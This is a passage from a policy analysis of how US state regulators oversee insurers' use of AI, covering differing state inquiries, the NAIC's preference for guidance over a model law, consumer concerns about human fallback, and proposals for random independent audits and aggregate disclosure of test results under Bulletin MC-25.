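Differences between states are a problem for national insurers. In November, California began asking insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). New York sent its own request around the time of Connecticut's proposal. The usual remedy is a common text from the NAIC, but Snyder had said earlier that industry representatives agreed that no model law was needed and preferred further guidance (NAIC, 2025). Guidance is less burdensome for insurers but leaves states more room to differ, so an industry that wants uniform rules may have to accept some binding ones.

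Consumer advocates worry that nobody will take responsibility when a model fails. Eric Ellsworth, who represents consumers at the NAIC, said insurers need a clear process for handing a case back to a person when the model can't deal with it. Otherwise consumers have a "nobody's home problem," as Hilton quoted him. He also warned that employees lose the knowledge to do the work once software takes over. Insurers could reply that keeping a full staff for work that software does well is expensive, but they could address much of the concern by having some employees regularly decide cases without the software. This would also check the software's accuracy.

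Another weakness is that Bulletin MC-25 has each insurer judge how risky its own AI is, and the insurer's annual certificate contains no test results. The Department can't inspect every model at every company, and insurers know their own systems best, so it is reasonable for them to do the first assessment as long as someone checks it. The Department could choose a few insurers at random each year and have independent experts repeat their tests. Every insurer would then have a reason to be honest, and most would never have to pay for the extra review.

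The confidentiality that reassures insurers also prevents customers from learning whether a company's AI treats them fairly. The Department could publish how many insurers tested their claims software, how many found serious faults and how long they took to fix them, without revealing a formula or naming a company. Regulators can argue that insurers will be more candid if their answers stay private, and publishing a fraud model's rules would help people evade it, but neither argument requires keeping all the results secret.
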